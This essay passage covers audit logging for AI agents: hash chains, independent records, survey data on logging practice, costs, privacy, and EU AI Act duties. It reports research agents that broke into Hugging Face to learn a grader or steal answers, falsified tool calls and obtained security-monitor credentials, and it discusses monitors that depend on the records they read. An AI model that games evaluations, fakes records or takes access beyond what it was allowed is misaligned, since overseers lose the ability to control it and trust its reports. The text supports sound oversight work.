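The agents' motive is the least settled question. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Better logs might not resolve this disagreement, because it is about why the agents acted as they did. A more direct test would be to put the research model in the same situation without the supposed motive, for example by telling it exactly how the grader works,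 and see whether it still attacks.

### What a chain of hashes can prove

An airline may need to show, months after a disputed refund, that nobody has edited the log. It can do this with hashes, the short codes that change when the text does. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the record of step $t$, $H$ is the function that computes the hash, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Run A has four steps, so its last hash, $h_4$, depends on all four records. If someone later changes the flight status in $r_2$, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different $h_2$, and therefore a different $h_3$ and an $h_4$ that doesn't match the original.

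The auditor needs a copy of the old $h_4$ that the editor can't reach. Otherwise the editor could change $r_2$, recompute the hashes that follow and leave a consistent chain. The airline could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. An editor could then make undetected changes only to records added since the last hash was sent.

| Problem | Would the chain expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the flight status after the run | Yes, if the auditor has a hash from before the change |
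| Someone deletes the last step | Yes, if the auditor has the hash that covered it |
| The logging software never stores the status lookup | No |
| A tool returns a false status and the software stores it | No |
| The clock was wrong when the software stored the entry | No |

In the last three cases, the chain starts from an incomplete or false record and preserves it. It would not have helped with the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts, which were already false when the software stored them. It could have helped with the board, where the doubt is about later changes. If OpenAI had been sending hashes of the board's contents to a separate system before 19 July, the investigators could have checked whether earlier messages had been changed.

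Digital signatures have a similar limit. Anyone could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key wrote the message, but the message may still be false. A signature also helps only readers who check it, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

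### A recorder the agent can't reach, and a second source

Whether an entry is true when the software writes it depends on where it is recorded. If a tool runs in the same environment as the agent and reports its own results, an agent that takes control of that environment can also control the entry. The airline should therefore record refund requests at a point the agent can't modify, such as a gateway in front of the payment system. The agent's account should have no permission to edit the log.

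OpenAI's experience shows that an agent may get further than its developers expect. On 19 July, agents obtained stored credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now plans to have automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of all its models that have tools, and claims its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But such monitors also depend on the records they read.

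So the airline needs to compare its record with one that somebody else keeps. For refunds, this could be the bank's list of payments. Suppose the transcripts contain 980 refunds, the bank lists 1,000 payments from the agent's account, and 970 of them match. Then 10 recorded refunds have no matching payment, which is an accuracy problem, and 30 payments have no recorded run, which is a coverage problem. If the airline compared only the totals, it would see a difference of only 20, although 40 entries don't match.

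The bank can't confirm that the agent looked up the flight before it paid. The airline would have to check the agent's record against the flight-status system's access log. A match would show that the lookup happened and when, but no outside system has an independent record of the agent's reasoning.

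## Why full records are seldom kept, read or published

An airline can only compare its agent's refunds with a bank statement if it has kept a record of them. The common complaint that companies don't keep such records treats four practices as one: logging what agents do, storing the full input and stated reason for each step, analysing the transcripts systematically, and publishing them. Some of these practices are now fairly ordinary, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

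### How common each practice is

Most companies that use agents probably log the agents' actions in some form. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or in pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, production monitoring, and comparisons of two versions on live users. Four of the other five built their benchmarks from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Much of this requires some logging, though response times and error counts would be enough for some monitoring.

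Users of commercial agents often see very little. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 prominent agents from public documentation up to the end of 2025:

| What the documentation offers users | Agents |
|---|---|
| A detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without a detailed trace of tool calls | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

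These counts don't show what the developers store, since a developer may keep full records without showing them to customers. The researchers may also have missed undocumented monitoring in some of the 12 agents, because they didn't test the agents and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

The evidence about the full input and the stated reason is indirect. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the text out by default, and the largest providers withhold their models' raw reasoning. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, so most of them probably couldn't have stored the raw reasoning. This evidence is fairly strong for reasoning but weaker for the rest of the input, because a company can easily change a default setting.

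*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that 15% of companies have infrastructure for explainable AI. The figure is second-hand and isn't specific to agents, so it doesn't help much here.

Systematic analysis seems to be less common than logging. Thirty-one people told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents, and could name several methods:

- 74% have people check the agent's work.
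- 52% use a language model as a judge.
- 42% use fixed rules.

These checks mostly cover the agent's output. Some of the interviewed teams, for example, have a model score its confidence in each response, send the low-confidence ones to an expert, and check a random sample of the rest. Even with this systematic process, a reviewer who approves a correct refund may never learn that the agent skipped the status lookup.

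Frequent human involvement is a reasonable excuse for this. In the same survey, 68% of agents took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and someone who sees an agent's work every few steps has less need to reconstruct it from a log. But the survey ended in October 2025, and the excuse gets weaker as agents work for longer on their own.

Even professional evaluators of agents leave many transcripts unread. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all 21,730 runs on their leaderboard but ran their automated analysis on only four of the nine benchmarks. They plan to extend it to all results. CAISI still describes shared practices and tools as a way to get more evaluators to review transcripts.

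Publication is no longer rare for public benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards of SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line tasks) have begun to release logs with their scores. Developers still rarely publish records of their own tests. Staufer and colleagues found neither internal safety results nor the transcripts behind them for 25 of the 30 agents.

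Companies seldom publish full records, but public leaderboards increasingly do. There is decent evidence that people seldom read the records. Full records are likely seldom kept, though basic logs are probably kept fairly often.

### Storage is cheap and reading isn't

The cost of storage is a poor reason for not keeping text records. The logs that Kapoor and colleagues released contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or about 10 gigabytes at roughly four characters per token. An airline with 10,000 conversations a day, of the same average length as those logs, would produce about 1.7 terabytes a year. Plain cloud storage for that amount costs well under $100 a month. Screenshots take far more space, and commercial tracing services usually charge more than plain storage does.

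Reading costs much more. In September 2025, according to the prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens of input and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. One pass through 2.5 billion tokens would therefore have cost

$$2{,}500 \times \$15 = \$37{,}500 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2{,}500 \times \$0.10 = \$250$$

The runs cost about $40,000. Having the expensive model read all their tokens once would have nearly doubled the bill, and refining a rubric takes several readings. The token count covers all the model calls, so it probably includes a lot of repeated history, and reading each transcript once would be cheaper. The cheap model makes reading affordable, but somebody then has to check whether its readings are good enough.

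Human review is even more expensive. Experts needed half an hour per run to label Who&When, and at that rate 21,730 runs would take one person more than five working years. The Hugging Face investigation spent about $300 of model credits on each transcript and still left much of the output unchecked.

### Formats and divided control

Incompatible software is the best-documented obstacle after the effort of reading the records. Kapoor and colleagues had to log calls to models from several providers, which had mismatched interfaces and counted tokens differently. They adopted an existing tracing tool, Weave, and found serious bugs in it. One change to OpenAI's interface broke several of their scaffolds.

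Some providers change the model behind a name without notice, and services that resell access to many models may, by default, use versions of the same model compressed to different degrees. Even a careful developer may therefore record the wrong model.

In-house software adds to the problem because automatic tracing may not cover it. Pan and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 teams they studied had built their own agent software instead of using a standard framework.

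Often no single company has the whole record. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and the customer writes part of the prompt and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agents, and the customer can't inspect the model. An investigator might need records from all three companies to reconstruct one step, and none of them has an obvious reason to combine those records.

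### Privacy, secrecy and leaked answers

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval from medical records, and the team relies on a contract that bars the model's provider from training on those records. A full record of that agent's work would duplicate the patients' files. OpenTelemetry gives sensitivity as one reason for leaving text out by default, so privacy has influenced the tools. It is not known how many companies keep less because of privacy.

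Trade secrets limit what companies publish. Pan and colleagues could interview teams only under confidentiality agreements, and they identify each team by a code such as C01. A transcript of an agent's run can reveal more than an interview, including the system prompt, the tools and the company's internal rules.

Providers worry that a competitor could copy a better model by training a cheaper one on its written reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw text. This concern explains why providers withhold reasoning from customers, but not why a customer such as an airline would fail to keep the text it does receive.

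Benchmark designers worry that published transcripts will reveal the answers, since a successful transcript contains both the task and a working solution. Agents have already found benchmark answers on public websites, though in datasets and research papers rather than in published transcripts. Designers can reduce the risk by releasing the logs as an encrypted archive with the key in the instructions. This keeps the text from software that collects web pages for training, but an agent that reads the instructions can still decrypt it.

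### Lawsuits and single numbers

A company might also avoid keeping records because a court could order it to hand them over. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them for a copyright case. The order is only weak evidence that companies record less because of lawsuits, though a company that did so would be unlikely to say so publicly. Kirgis and colleagues don't include this concern among the objections they expect. A full record can also help the company. For example, the airline could use the transcript to check a passenger's claim that the agent promised her €600.

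The last explanation is that a pass rate is much easier to report than a transcript. It fits in a table, and anyone can see which of two models did better. In the Agent Index, nine of the 30 agents had capability benchmark results, but only four had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's tests and risks. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because developers may have other reasons to publish good scores and leave out the rest.

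Even the single number can be hard to compare across models. When Kapoor and colleagues searched earlier work for results on their nine benchmarks, they found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold. On the other seven, readers who compared models were often comparing scaffolds as well.

### Cheaper to do, harder to skip

Kirgis and colleagues attribute all this to two causes: good log analysis takes time and money, and there is "too little accountability for skipping it". They present this as their belief and don't test it, but other evidence fits. The time and expense described above support the first cause. As for accountability, 38% of practitioners told Pan and colleagues that technical performance, which includes reliability, was their top priority, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. A team with those priorities will read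 transcripts only when it thinks they will help fix the agent.

The diagnosis leads to two kinds of remedy, those that make the work cheaper and those that make it awkward not to do it.

**Shared formats** belong to the first kind. They would let one scanner read logs from many scaffolds, which would directly address the problem Kapoor and colleagues had. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the current variety of formats has some value, because the field might otherwise settle on a poor one too early. But a shared format doesn't help if companies leave the text out, as OpenTelemetry's format allows.

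Raza and colleagues propose a fixed set of contents instead, called the Minimal Explanation Packet, with a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, hashes of the evidence, and any changes in policy or fairness measures. The packet would be much easier to read than a million tokens, but it would fail the rebuild test because neither a summary nor a hash can reproduce the model's input text. They haven't tried it on a deployed system. It could work well as a cover sheet for a full record.

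Better tools should also help. Kirgis and colleagues want these tools to come with already validated rubrics. That would save work, though users would still need to check the rubrics on their own transcripts.

**Redaction** is the obvious way to protect privacy, but it is hard to remove every personal detail. Suppose a transcript contains 20 personal details and the software removes each with 99% reliability. The chance of removing all of them is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so about 180 of every 1,000 published transcripts would still contain at least one. Details that seem harmless alone, such as a flight, a date and a seat, can also identify someone when combined.

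Redaction can also remove evidence of how an agent behaved. If an agent treats passengers differently because of their names, a transcript with every name replaced by "PASSENGER" can't show it. The airline could give each passenger a consistent substitute name, so that a reader can tell when two messages concern the same person, but anyone studying the effect of the names would still need the original transcript.

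**Gated access** would let approved evaluators read the original transcripts, confirm or dispute a score, and publish their conclusions without the text. This would work well to keep test answers from leaking and reasonably well to protect trade secrets. Reading the transcripts would still take as much work, and everyone else would have to trust the evaluators. The company may also control what the evaluators can reveal, as OpenAI did when it limited the number of excerpts of raw reasoning in the Hugging Face report.

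Releasing logs with results addresses accountability more directly than the other remedies. Kirgis and colleagues want this to be the default for model releases, benchmarks and leaderboards, with gated access where necessary. A developer that published a score without logs would then have to explain why.

People other than the publishers can read published logs. Kapoor and colleagues left much of their own data unanalysed, but Kirgis and colleagues relied partly on public logs, including logs from this leaderboard and from SWE-bench, for their catalogue of benchmark faults. A bigger concern than unread logs is that a developer could run a test several times and release only the set of runs with the fewest embarrassing results, unless the rules require it to list every run.

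They also suggest a public register of known faults in each benchmark, which would probably take the least work of their proposals. It would have been useful in their own work, since they learned of the Amazon team's overlapping findings on τ-bench only after finishing their own check.

These remedies do little about ordinary deployments. An airline doesn't publish a score for its refund agent, so nobody can ask for the logs behind it. Kirgis and colleagues say that companies using agents should help decide which failures evaluators look for, since they know which ones would be costly in their business. But whether those companies keep records of their own agents depends mostly on their interests and the law.

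### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has three provisions on logs, all for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An airline's agent for screening job applicants would normally count as high-risk, so it is a better example here than the airline's agent for refunding tickets, which falls in neither group.

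| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | It must keep the automatic logs that are under its control |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | It must keep the automatic logs that are under its control |

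Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this. Financial institutions keep the logs with the other documents that financial law requires.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. One reason it gives for the changes is that technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

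If a company puts its screening agent on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. It isn't obvious which changes to an agent are significant. Replacing the model but keeping the same prompts could change how the agent treats applicants, yet the company might describe it as routine maintenance. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

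The three provisions require a record of events, but not of the basis for a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the events must be relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and for monitoring of its operation by the deployer. There is no general list of fields to record. A log entry such as "application 4417 rejected, 10:14" records an event, and the article does not expressly require the applicant's CV, the prompt or the agent's stated reason.

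A regulator could argue that the article requires more. If a log left out applicants' ages, it would be hard to identify the risk that a screening agent rejects older applicants. The article also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves room for a stricter reading. The standards may settle this. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers a guide to record-keeping, but it isn't legally binding.

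Article 12 specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a face in a crowd. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is closer to a decision record, since it includes some of the input and names the human reviewers. But the input is required only when the system finds a match, so if the system misses a wanted person, the minimum log won't contain the image it missed.

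The phrase "under their control" can exclude an agent's raw reasoning from the records that companies must keep. If the maker of the screening agent buys its model from OpenAI, neither the maker nor the airline has the raw reasoning, so neither has to keep it. OpenAI has the text, but supplying the model doesn't by itself make it the provider of the screening system. The maker and the airline could therefore both meet their duties with the most informative part of the record missing.

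Article 86 comes closer to covering the basis for a decision. It lets people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The airline might have to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her. But it could write that explanation afterwards, and without a full record neither the airline nor the applicant could check it.

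The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess whether they comply. This power may turn out to be more useful than the general duty. The Office can also demand access to the companies' systems and explanations of them, and fine companies that refuse. But a retention order can't recover data that a company has deleted or never stored, such as an agent's inputs.

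### The case against recording everything

A complete record of an agent is also a record of the people who use it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of the deployed agents mainly serve the company's own employees. If an employee asks a personnel agent about sick leave or how to report a manager, the full transcript shows who asked, when and in what words. An employer that collected it to debug the agent could later use it to judge the employee. Customers have similar reasons to worry. A passenger who asks for a refund and explains that she missed her flight because of a miscarriage may not expect anyone to store her explanation for years.

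The usual response is to restrict who can read the records and for what purpose. This helps, but it depends on the company following its own rules after circumstances change, such as when a new owner or a court wants the data. Deleting the records avoids this problem. Raza and colleagues point out that EU data protection law already limits how long companies can keep personal data and in some cases requires them to delete it, so the law gives companies reasons to delete records as well as to keep them.

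Stored records are also a target for intruders, and the detail and completeness that make them good evidence make a leak worse. A full record combines information usually kept in separate systems, including booking details, medical notes, internal policies and any passwords that tools returned. An intruder who gets into the log may not need to break into anything else. The intruder could even be an agent, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July.

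Finally, records that nobody reads do little to justify these risks. An airline that stores every conversation but never reviews them takes on the privacy risk without getting any of the improvements. Its managers may also feel safer than they should, because they can say that all the agent's decisions are on file.

Full records that nobody reads are of little use for routine monitoring, but they are still worth keeping in case somebody needs them later. Nobody reads most flight recorder data, yet investigators use it after a crash. With agents, the need for a record may take a while to become clear. One team told Pan and colleagues that its insurance agent's mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

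A company could try to limit the risks by keeping records of only a random sample of runs. That works for common problems but not for rare ones. If an agent makes 50 serious mistakes in a year and the company keeps 1% of its runs, the chance that the sample contains none of them is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

A better compromise is to keep everything for a limited time and then delete most of the text. The airline might store full records for six months, then keep only the actions, amounts and times. It would keep the full text for longer if a refund was unusually large, a scanner flagged the run or the passenger complained. If a passenger first complained about an ordinary refund in the seventh month, the full text would already be deleted, so the airline should set the period based on how late its complaints usually arrive.
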